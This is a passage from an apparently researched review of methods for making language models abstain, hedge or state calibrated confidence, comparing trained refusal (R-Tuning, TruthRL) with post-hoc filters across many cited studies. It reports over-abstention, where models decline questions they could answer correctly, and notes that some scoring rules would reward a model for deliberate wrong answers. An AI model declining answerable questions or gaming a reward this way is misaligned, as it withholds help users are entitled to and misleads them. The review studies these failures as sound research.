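Models trained with TruthRL still answer a good share of questions, which Che and colleagues say is consistent with the theory. TruthRL sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so there is no larger penalty for GRPO's normalisation to cancel out. With this penalty, answering every question loses points on average only if the model is right less than half the time. Che and colleagues suggest the model may have done better than that on the training questions, particularly with documents supplied.

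This explanation probably isn't enough. On PopQA, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B was wrong about half the time even on the 37% of answers it was most confident in, so it must be wrong on more than half of all the questions. Answering everything would therefore lose points even with a penalty of 1. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained this model on PopQA with TruthRL, it still answered about 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

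The shared readout is the condition most likely to have failed. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to write reasoning before it answered or declined, which gives it information about the particular question. Che and colleagues' models had to choose with their first token, before reasoning, and most of their training questions were hard ones carrying a penalty of 4.5. Both choices make it easier for training on the hard questions to make the model decline the others too. An experiment that separately varied the penalty, the mixture of questions and the point at which the model can decline could show which matters most.

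Ordinary training may still come close to these conditions. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 models on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, all but a few of those tested, had negative scores at a penalty of 1. If those models decline whenever their confidence falls below a sharp threshold, training them on that scoring rule would at first push them to decline more. That is a strong assumption, and an initial push towards declining doesn't mean that a model will end up declining everything.

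## Can a model hedge or answer in part instead of declining?

A model that isn't sure of an answer can still give it with a warning, or give only the part it is sure of. If the model has underestimated what it knows, the user gets a right answer with an unneeded warning, which is better than no answer. Models can learn to state their confidence while still giving nearly as many right answers. It is less clear whether they express doubt about the answers that are wrong, or whether readers use the warnings sensibly.

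### One question, four responses

Take the question of where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, which one of the R-Tuning models called impossible to answer. Imagine a model that, over ten tries, says Paris six times, Lyon twice, and Versailles and Rome once each. Assume also that these shares are accurate, so that on questions like this one its favourite answer is right 60% of the time. It could respond in four ways:

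| Response | Example | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't know." | none given |
| Answer with a probability | "Paris, with about 60% confidence." | 60% |
| Answer with a verbal hedge | "I think it was Paris, but I'm not sure." | 60% |
| Less specific answer | "Somewhere in France." | 90% |

The model would give the same refusal if its best guess had a 1% chance of being right. The other responses give the user usable information. Someone doing a crossword can write in "Paris", and someone engraving a plaque can start by checking the records there. A stated probability lets each user decide how much doubt is too much, instead of leaving that decision to the developer.

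If a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, refusing to answer them prevents 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps all 100 answers, with the same warning on each. So hedging is better only if readers pay attention to the warning, while refusing also protects readers who would ignore it.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence in each answer, for example as "61%" or "medium". They believed they were the first to show that a model could express well-calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. Calibrated means that answers given with 61% confidence are right 61% of the time.

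To make the labels, they measured how often GPT-3 got each kind of question right and used that percentage as the target confidence for every question of that kind. They admit this is crude. GPT-3 gets most products of two-digit numbers wrong, so it might learn to report low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100". They trained on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and kept GPT-3's original answers, so the training could change only the stated confidence.

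They then tested the model on two other sets of questions, one where each question had many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and one with multiplication and division. The table gives the average squared gap, in percent, between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A right answer given with 50% confidence scores 25.

| Source of the confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
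|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave its own answer, untrained | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| One fixed number for every question | 34.1 | 15.3 |

On the first set, the trained reports were clearly the best of the three. On the second, they were no better than repeating one number for every question, and worse than the model's probabilities before any training. The reports on the first set were also too low. GPT-3 typically got 21% of the training questions right and 65% of these, and it hadn't fully adjusted to the easier questions. This is similar to a model learning to decline on hard trivia and then declining too much elsewhere, but here the user still sees the answer.

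The wording of the labels hardly mattered. When Lin and colleagues replaced the five labels from "lowest" to "highest" with arbitrary first names, such as "john" and "sam", the results were very slightly better. The model was learning which label went with which kind of question, regardless of what the label meant.

Two of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested add a confidence level, as a percentage or a phrase, before the answers to known questions and keep the apology for unknown ones. The table compares both with the basic version for Llama 2 13B Chat.

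| Test and measure | Basic version | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, known questions declined | 9.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| TriviaQA, unknown questions declined | 47.7% | 61.1% | 58.9% |
| Natural Questions (clear ones only), known declined | 9.8% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Natural Questions (clear ones only), unknown declined | 31.0% | 47.3% | 51.1% |
| Questions on scientific papers from 2023, declined | 34.2% | 87.3% | 79.9% |
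| Easy questions the model wrote itself, declined | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Stating confidence made the model decline many more unknown questions, and only a few more known ones on the first two sets. Needless refusals fell on the easy questions. The effect is large given that the refusal targets stayed the same. Yang and colleagues think the confidence statements gave the model a finer signal about the limits of its knowledge.

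These models still decline, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they hedged instead. Yang and colleagues also scored only whether a response contained an apology or a right answer, not whether the stated confidence was accurate.

### Rewarding an honest number

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence report together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model this reward, where q is the confidence it states and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

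reward = Y − (q − Y)²

The second part is the Brier score that Che and colleagues used to repair models that decline everything. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Reporting 100% would score 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. Reporting 90% would average 0.27, and reporting 0% would average zero.

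A model that reports its true chance p of being right earns p² on average. Since p² is never negative, answering this way is never worse on average than staying silent, as it can be when wrong answers are penalized. The average reward also rises with p, so the model gains by finding better answers as well as by being honest about bad ones.

Some scoring rules reward deliberate errors. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure of honesty, the same model would earn 0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.07, but it would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. By this calculation, a model gains from deliberate errors whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version never rewards such errors.

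Damani and colleagues' reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. Its average value grows with p², so a model that improves from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right gains less than 0.01. Che and colleagues give a right answer twice the weight, so the same improvement raises their reward by almost 0.06. Damani and colleagues' version should work best on questions the model already has a fair chance of getting right.

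Researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had no chat training, using 20,000 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed to answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and took the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotPotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error |
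|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The honest-confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotPotQA by 0.9 points. Models trained with TruthRL, which rewards refusals, gave 15% to 35% fewer right answers than the same models trained for right answers alone. The tasks differ, but the smaller loss makes sense because the honest-confidence model always answers, so it can't lose a right answer by declining. However, about 38% of its answers are wrong, and the user has to rely on the confidence figure to avoid them.

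A model that reported 62% confidence every time would have a calibration error of almost zero but would not help the user judge any particular answer. Its Brier score would be about 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.69, well above the 0.50 of the model trained only for right answers, but it still gave many wrong answers with high confidence.

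Damani and colleagues say that a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. They also found that the model could express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. Training the model first on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis improved its calibration on unfamiliar questions, but for models trained on mathematics, accuracy on those questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

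Users could also have software hide any answer whose stated confidence is too low. Arora and colleagues tried this on mathematics with models trained on the same reward. Their own method, which trains the model to decline, gave more correct answers and fewer errors.

### What a reader can infer

A long answer contains many claims, so a single confidence score can't describe them all. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then assign accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions. For example, when clinical notes lead doctors to give a diagnosis a 60% probability, that diagnosis should be right in 60% of those cases.

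The training has two steps. First, the untuned model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merges them into one, with statements of confidence that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary might give the answer as "very probably Alt-J". The original model is then fine-tuned to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a reader uses each paragraph the model writes to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Reinforcement learning rewards the paragraph with the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

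The question about Le Bas shows what this rewards. Suppose the reader considers only the four cities that the model named, and the right answer is Paris 60% of the time, Lyon 20%, and Versailles and Rome 10% each. For each response, the table shows how the reader might spread their belief and the average reward. The reward is never above zero, so closer to zero is better.

| Response | Reader's belief in Paris, Lyon, Versailles, Rome | Average reward |
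|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | −1.86 |
| "I don't know." | 25% each | −1.39 |
| "Somewhere in France, almost certainly." | 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | −1.31 |
| "Paris, with about 60% confidence." | 60%, 13%, 13%, 13% | −1.11 |
| All four cities with their probabilities | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | −1.09 |

A hedged answer is better than a refusal. Band and colleagues make the same point about abstentions, which give the user no plausible claims and no idea how likely they are. Listing the alternatives in a hedged answer helps a little more than naming only the most likely one. A refusal is still better than a confident answer that is wrong 40% of the time, which is the usual argument for teaching models to abstain.

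The logarithmic score gives the model no incentive to make deliberate errors here. The reward depends on the probability the reader gives to the right answer, and the model doesn't choose the question, so misleading the reader can only lower the reward.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way. Its long answers were about as accurate as those of models tuned for factual accuracy and significantly better calibrated, whether models or people judged them. The advantage carried over to scientific and biomedical questions, and to writing biographies, which was not part of the training. This is better evidence of transfer than most abstention methods have. The first step may be a weakness because it measures confidence by how often the model repeats a claim. If the untuned model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake appears in the summary as a certainty, and only the second step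 can correct that.

### Less specific answers

In the example, "somewhere in France" is right 90% of the time because it covers three of the four cities. A model could choose how specific to be by adding up the probabilities of the answers each claim covers, then giving the most specific claim whose total reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 50% it would say Paris, and at 80% it would say France. At 95%, it would have to say something like "in Europe" or decline.

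This calculation needs only the sampled answers and a way to tell which ones imply the broader claim. The semantic-entropy method of Tjandra and colleagues, which groups answers that imply each other, already does something similar. For broader claims, the implication has to hold in only one direction, since "Paris" implies "France" but not the reverse.

A model can make an answer almost certain to be true by making it so broad that it contains almost no information, such as "On Earth" for the question about Le Bas. So the training would have to reward answers for being specific as well as true, and the right balance depends on what the user needs. "France" is enough for someone who wants to know which country's archives to search, but for someone who needs the city, its reward in the table is only slightly higher than that of a refusal.

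Most of the training described so far would discourage broader answers, because the usual grading compares a response with a short reference. Cheng and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer, so "somewhere in France" would count as wrong. A three-way reward would then give it −1, while a refusal earns 0. Artificial Analysis has a grade for partly correct answers on its factual benchmark, but its Omniscience Index counted them as 0, the same as declining.

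A model trained to give broad answers could also become too vague. If it said "France" when it would have answered "Paris" correctly nine times in ten, the user would lose useful information, but the false-abstention rate would not capture this loss because the model did not decline. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the tuned model's answers with the most specific correct answers it gives when forced to be specific, which is harder than counting refusals.

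### Removing or flagging single claims

In a long answer, a model can hedge on one sentence and state the rest plainly. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* gives an example in which a model states that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure. The 2024 paper calls a response faithful if the decisiveness of every claim matches the model's confidence in it. A model that wrapped both claims in "I think" would fail this test if it had no doubt that Obama is a politician. A false claim stated firmly would pass if the model was confident in it, because the test compares the wording with the model's confidence and not with the truth.

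A developer can also train the model to leave out uncertain claims, as Becker and colleagues did by rewriting the training responses. Their model made about half as many true claims in biographies as the ordinarily tuned model and declined half of the requests.

The published totals imply that the ordinarily tuned model made about 9,000 false claims and the other model about 2,000. These estimates come from dividing each model's true claims by the share of its claims that were true, then subtracting the true claims. So the training removed roughly 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones. Both models made about ten true claims per biography they wrote, which suggests that much of the lost content was in the biographies the other model declined to write. But those were mostly of people about whom the ordinary model made things up, so the ordinary model probably made more than ten true claims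 about each of the remaining people, and some of the loss must have come from shorter answers too.

Flagging would have kept those 2,500 true claims on the page, along with the 7,000 false ones. It is better than both removal and ordinary tuning only for a reader who checks flagged claims or gives them less weight. For a reader who skips every flagged claim, it is no better than removal, and for one who ignores the flags, it is no better than ordinary tuning.

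*UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for hedging in long answers, tries several ways to get models to flag uncertain claims. The simplest is a prompt that tells the model to express uncertainty about any claim it is unsure of. Another adds ten worked examples. A third shows two responses to each example question, one with only confident claims and one with hedges, so that the model can learn when to hedge as well as how. In the fourth, the model writes a draft and then rewrites it to make its uncertainty about particular claims explicit. *UNCLE* also tests three ways of training models to flag claims.

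### Does stated confidence track the truth?

Hedging instead of declining helps most if the model doubts the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a study by a Google DeepMind researcher, suggests that models often don't. Kumaran tested models in two stages. First, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told there would be a second stage. Then it saw its own answer and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know".

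Kumaran tested eight models, counting Qwen3 235B twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. In 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC gap of 0.16. For the four models that didn't reason before answering, the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68. The probability these models gave to the option they chose did better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

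If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict that decision very well, even if it is only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct. A gap between how well confidence predicts withholding and how well it predicts correctness therefore proves little by itself. To address this, Kumaran removed from the confidence ratings whatever the option probabilities could already predict. The remainder still predicted the decision to withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In these models, the part of stated confidence that goes beyond the option probabilities seems to reflect how willing the model is to commit to its answer.

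The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. After the model answered but before the prompt mentioned the second stage, a probe could predict whether it would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers.

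If the same internal state drives hedging and declining, a model that declines too many questions it knows the answers to will probably hedge on those questions instead. Replacing refusals with hedges would then not improve the model's judgement, but each mistake would do less harm because the user would still get the answer.

A model can also be asked for its confidence before it answers, though this is harder. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models to do this, using the share of the model's possible responses that would be right as the target. An advance estimate would let a system send a doubtful question elsewhere without waiting for the answer. But in Gemma 4, a probe that read the activations before the model answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Those questions were multiple choice, and the model had to compare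 the options, so prediction may work better on open questions.

There are two good replies to Kumaran. First, as Kumaran stresses, stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. With reasoning models, it did so better than the option probabilities in four of the seven cases where both were available, perhaps because a reasoning model has mostly resolved its uncertainty before it writes the final answer. Second, the method of removing the shared part depends on the option probabilities being a good measure of what the model knows, which is less likely for reasoning models.

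The other reply is that training can improve the reports. Kumaran tested existing models and suggests that their training may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness. Damani and colleagues' reward ties confidence to correctness, and it raised the AUROC for correctness on unfamiliar questions from 0.54 in the untrained model to 0.68. Researchers could run Kumaran's two-stage test on a model trained with that reward to see whether it also closes the gap.

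### Hedging everything

A model that adds "I'm not sure" to every answer never declines, but its hedges don't show which answers are less reliable, so users have to check them all. This is another form of over-abstention, and counting refusals would not detect it.

Early results with GPT-3 show that a learned hedge can be a weak sign of error. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), the model learned to add expressions of uncertainty to its answers. It was right 74% of the time when it added one and 83% when it didn't, so a user who threw out every hedged answer would lose almost three right answers for each error avoided. When the model was instead trained to add expressions of certainty, it was right 79% of the time with or without them.

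Some evidence suggests that hedging doesn't spread to unrelated tasks. Yang and colleagues had two models rate responses to requests such as summaries and creative writing, on a scale of 1 to 10. The model trained to put its confidence into words averaged 5.54 from one judge and 8.61 from the other, compared with 5.56 and 8.62 before the training. Hedging in its summaries and stories should have lowered the ratings by more than this. But these requests are very different from trivia questions, and the judges gave general ratings rather than counting hedges.

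A better test would use the known questions researchers use to measure false abstention, and count how often the model hedges an answer it gets right nearly every time. The count would have to give more weight to stronger hedges, because "I'm fairly sure" is a small mistake on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, while "I really don't know, but perhaps" is a large one.

### What readers do with a hedge

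One might worry that people will ignore hedges and take every answer at face value. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase. Some of the results were:

| Opening phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |

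These readers reacted so strongly to hedges that the phrases expressing the least confidence had nearly the same effect as a refusal. If a model answers "I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris" on questions where Paris is right 60% of the time, almost nobody will use the answer, even when it is right. But most people relied on answers with a phrase like "I believe it's", which a model might use for answers it gets right only half the time.

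The differences between similar phrases are less reliable. Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 12-point gap between "I believe" and "I'm pretty sure" could easily be chance. Reliance is also measured only as yes or no, so it doesn't capture readers who don't rely on a hedged answer but may still use it as a starting point for a search, which they can't do with a refusal.

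Numbers avoid some of this, because in theory 60% means much the same to everyone. Band and colleagues' approach is more general because it trains the model on the probabilities a reader ends up with, which rewards whatever wording produces the right ones. But they define calibration for a particular reader, and a model calibrated for one reader may not be calibrated for another. If training uses a simulated reader who takes "maybe" to mean 40%, and real people take it to mean "no", the model will learn to hedge in a way that causes people to discard answers they should have used.

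## Is the decision to abstain better made outside the model?

When a model reports its confidence along with an answer, the user can decide whether to trust it, or software can withhold every answer whose confidence is too low, which is called post-hoc selection. In direct comparisons on factual questions, post-hoc selection has done about as well as the best models trained to decline, and better than the others. It does much worse when users' questions differ from the ones developers used to set it up.

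### Answer everything, then withhold

The model answers every question. An estimator then gives each answer a confidence score, and the software shows the answer if the score reaches a threshold and "I don't know" if it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested four estimators. The one that takes the least compute averages the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. For P(True), they show the model its own answer in a new prompt, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the reply. The other two are semantic entropy, calculated here from ten more answers to each question, and a probe of the model's activations at the end of its answer.

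Developers usually set the threshold on held-out questions, as *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) does. They choose a target error rate, then use the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among shown answers at or below it. With a small sample, the measured error rate can be too low. If 5 of 100 shown answers are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore applies the target to an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is safer but withholds more correct answers.

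Making the decision outside the model helps with over-abstention mainly because the model still produces an answer, even when the software withholds it. If a model answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the answer without retraining. Developers can also grade the withheld answers, which gives them a forced-answer test without a separate run.

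When a model trained to abstain declines a question, there is no answer to recover. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model as a filter, which could withhold more answers but couldn't restore those the model had declined to give. Asking again sometimes works, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with logic puzzles, but it requires generating another response, and the model may decline again.

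### The same number of answers

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal coverage, using Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted the questions each abstention-trained model answered, then set the filter's threshold to show the same number of answers. Because both methods give the same number of answers, the one with the lower risk also gives more right answers.

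They applied the filters to the untuned models and to copies trained only for accuracy, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table gives the average risk, in percent, over the nine pairings of model and question set. Each row uses the trained method's own coverage.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Untuned, semantic entropy | Untuned, probe | Accuracy-trained, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained, probe |
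|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, r = +0.5 | 28.08 | 31.40 | 31.46 | 27.46 | 25.95 |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 27.39 | 26.04 |
| TruthRL, r = −0.5 | 27.33 | 30.97 | 31.18 | 26.97 | 25.88 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 25.53 | 22.55 |

R-Tuning did worse than every filter, including those on the untuned model. The largest gap in its row, from a risk of 28.98% to 20.86%, is with a filter that used both accuracy training and a probe. With the probe alone, risk was 24.77%, so accuracy training accounts for about half of the gap. On TriviaQA, R-Tuned Llama and the accuracy-trained Llama with a probe both answered about 74 questions in 100. R-Tuned Llama got about 65 right and the filtered model about 69.

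R-Tuning's withheld answers can also be recovered, because the version tested labels each answer as sure or unsure. It did worse than the filters either because its labels were a worse guide to which answers to withhold or because the tuning made the answers worse.

TruthRL did much better against the filters. Its average risk was 3 to 5 points lower than that of either filter on the untuned models. A probe on the accuracy-trained model had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but by only 1.5 points on average. I wouldn't make much of that lead, because it comes entirely from Qwen3 8B, where the probe had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by about 5 points on average. On the other two models, the probe had lower risk in only eight of 18 comparisons, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average. The 27 comparisons also contain less evidence than the count suggests, because they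 are nine settings repeated at three values of r, and changing r barely affected TruthRL's coverage.

### Better answers or better refusals?

An abstention method can reduce risk by turning wrong answers into right ones or by declining the questions that the model would have got wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula, which can be written as:

risk = (w − (1 − c) × D) ÷ c − A

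Here w is the share of all questions that the untuned model got wrong, and c is coverage. D is the share of declined questions that the untuned model got wrong, so it measures how well the method chooses what to decline. A is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered.

Of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5 7B gets 398 wrong before TruthRL training. After training, it declines 273. It had previously got 86.2% of those wrong, so declining removes 235 errors. Better answers to the remaining questions remove a net 45 more. That leaves 118 errors among 727 answers, a risk of 16.2%.

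Using semantic entropy to withhold 273 of the untuned model's answers removes 237 errors (86.8% of the withheld answers), two more than TruthRL removed by declining. The filter can't improve the remaining answers, so it leaves 161 errors and a risk of 22.1%. TruthRL's advantage here comes entirely from answering more accurately.

The same holds on average across all nine settings. The table gives D for TruthRL at r = 0 and for filters on the untuned models. The figure for random withholding is the average share of questions the untuned models got wrong, calculated from the published results.

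| Who or what chooses | Extra work for each question | Withheld or declined answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | about 55% |
| Word probabilities | Almost none | 59.5% |
| P(True) | One more prompt | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, compared by meaning | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | None | 84.3% |

Word probabilities did hardly better than chance. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) give a likely reason in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. A model that reasons in writing has usually settled on an answer before stating it, so the probability of the final words mostly reflects whether they fit the preceding reasoning. Anyone who tested only this estimator would conclude that abstention training teaches much better judgement than a filter can provide.

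D checks declined questions against the untuned model's answers, so it counts a refusal as justified even if TruthRL taught the model the fact it declined to state. A forced-answer test on the trained model would find these refusals. Training improved the answers the model did give, so there are probably some such refusals, and 84.3% may be slightly too high.

If a filter can match TruthRL's refusals, it makes sense to train the model to answer well and leave abstention to the filter. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points and lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage. But for Llama, the confidence estimators that rely on the model's own output often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after the training.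 Developers would have to refit it for each new version of a model, but fitting a simple classifier takes far less computation than tuning the model again.

### A learned selector and unfamiliar questions

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to improve the estimator itself. They used Qwen3-14B and a score that gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above τ. They tested τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85.

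The baseline was P(True), converted into a probability using 500 TriviaQA questions. The selector was the same model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, four to each of 2,000 questions, to predict which were right. Both methods were then tested on the same answers to new questions. The table's figures are averages over the two thresholds and, for the selector, also over three training runs.

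| Test and method | Coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| TriviaQA, selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Natural Questions, P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Natural Questions, selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA the selector showed more answers, and fewer of them were wrong. The selector must have learned to use information that the old P(True) score leaves out, because fitting that score to the same 8,000 extra labels changed almost nothing.

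The selector's coverage gain appears almost entirely at the stricter threshold. At 0.65 both methods showed about 40% of the answers, and the selector reduced risk from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85 the old filter showed two answers out of 2,000, while the selector showed 20.9%. Without the conversion to probabilities, P(True) had let through right answers to about 46% of the questions on average, so at 0.85 the converted score withheld more than 900 right answers. A filter with a poor estimator can over-abstain as badly as a model that has collapsed into declining everything, although here a lower threshold brings back many of the withheld answers.

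On Natural Questions, the selector scored lower than always abstaining would have. It still separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.79, against 0.65 for P(True)), so the main problem was the threshold. Terven and colleagues had converted scores into probabilities on TriviaQA, and a score that corresponded to an 85% chance of being correct on that dataset corresponded to a much lower chance on harder questions. At τ = 0.85, 34% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been. The marking was also strict, requiring an exact match. After Terven and colleagues corrected the cases that a person had reviewed, the selector's score rose to −0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

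Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same problem with a filter based on P(True), tested on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, a filter calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA did worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.5, a filter calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still useful.

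When the calibration questions resembled the test questions, the filter kept far more right answers than asking the models to decide. Moon's prompt gave the models a 50% threshold and told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain". They answered about 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The filter showed answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those were right. When forced to answer every question, the models got roughly 47% right. By these averages, the prompt lost nearly nine in ten of the answers they knew, and the filter lost about three in ten. At a threshold of 0.75, the two methods scored about the same.

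Training the estimator on some unfamiliar questions may help it with new subjects. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a separate predictor of a question-answering model's errors, including data from outside the model's own training set. With the model's accuracy held at 80%, the predictor let it answer 56% of a mixed set of questions, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities. The outside data didn't have to come from the same source as the test questions.

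### What training abstention in still offers

A model trained to abstain needs no second component and can decline in a single response, whereas semantic entropy requires eleven answers to each question. A probe takes much less compute than semantic entropy, but it needs labelled answers for training. Moon found that a P(True) filter for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored below always abstaining at 0.75 when calibrated on 100 labelled questions, but above it when calibrated on 200. For long responses, a filter that scores the finished answer also has to wait for the model to finish writing.

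Rodriguez and Rohrbach add that a separate selector has to learn much of what the answering model has already learned, and that many selectors need internal activations that companies don't expose for their commercial models. A company that runs its own model can use these selectors, but one that uses a model through an API often can't.

Released weights are a stronger reason to train the model itself to abstain. A developer can put a filter in front of its own service, but people who download the model can run it without one and get every guess the filter would have withheld. A model trained to abstain keeps doing so wherever it runs, at least until someone fine-tunes it again or changes the prompt.

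The prompt can greatly affect how often a model answers, though. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised that to more than 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, so this result doesn't apply to trained abstention in general.

Reinforcement learning didn't produce consistent gains in Terven and colleagues' study either. Its best version answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours plus 1.8 hours of data preparation. But each of those 12 runs used only 504 questions, so the results are weak evidence against the approach.

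On mathematics, the evidence favours training the model to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained for one error penalty each with a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers they withheld below a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and the penalty-trained models did better at every other penalty, most clearly at the highest. Arora and colleagues also got better results by training a model to decline than by filtering answers. Both studies filtered by stated confidence, so neither shows how training would compare with a probe or semantic entropy.

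Another option is to train the model's stated confidence and let the user set the threshold. Rodriguez and Rohrbach pool a model's answers to many questions, sort them by stated confidence and find the lowest threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit. They reward right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalize the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer stated with 70% confidence earns 0.04 and one stated with 30% loses 0.04. They repeat this for several error limits so that one model can serve users who tolerate different amounts of error.

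One measure was the largest share of questions a model could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. After training on mathematics with the new reward, this share was 42.4% on mathematics and 15.9% on general knowledge and reasoning. With a separate classifier it was 33.6% and 1.5%, so the classifier transferred much worse. With the Brier-style reward of Damani and colleagues it was 0.8% and 4.9%, but a few errors can reduce the figure to zero when a model gives many answers the same top confidence. The error rate among answered questions, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 12.5% on mathematics with the new reward and 19.3% with the Brier-style reward. On the other subjects the rates were almost the same, at 37.7% and 38.7%.

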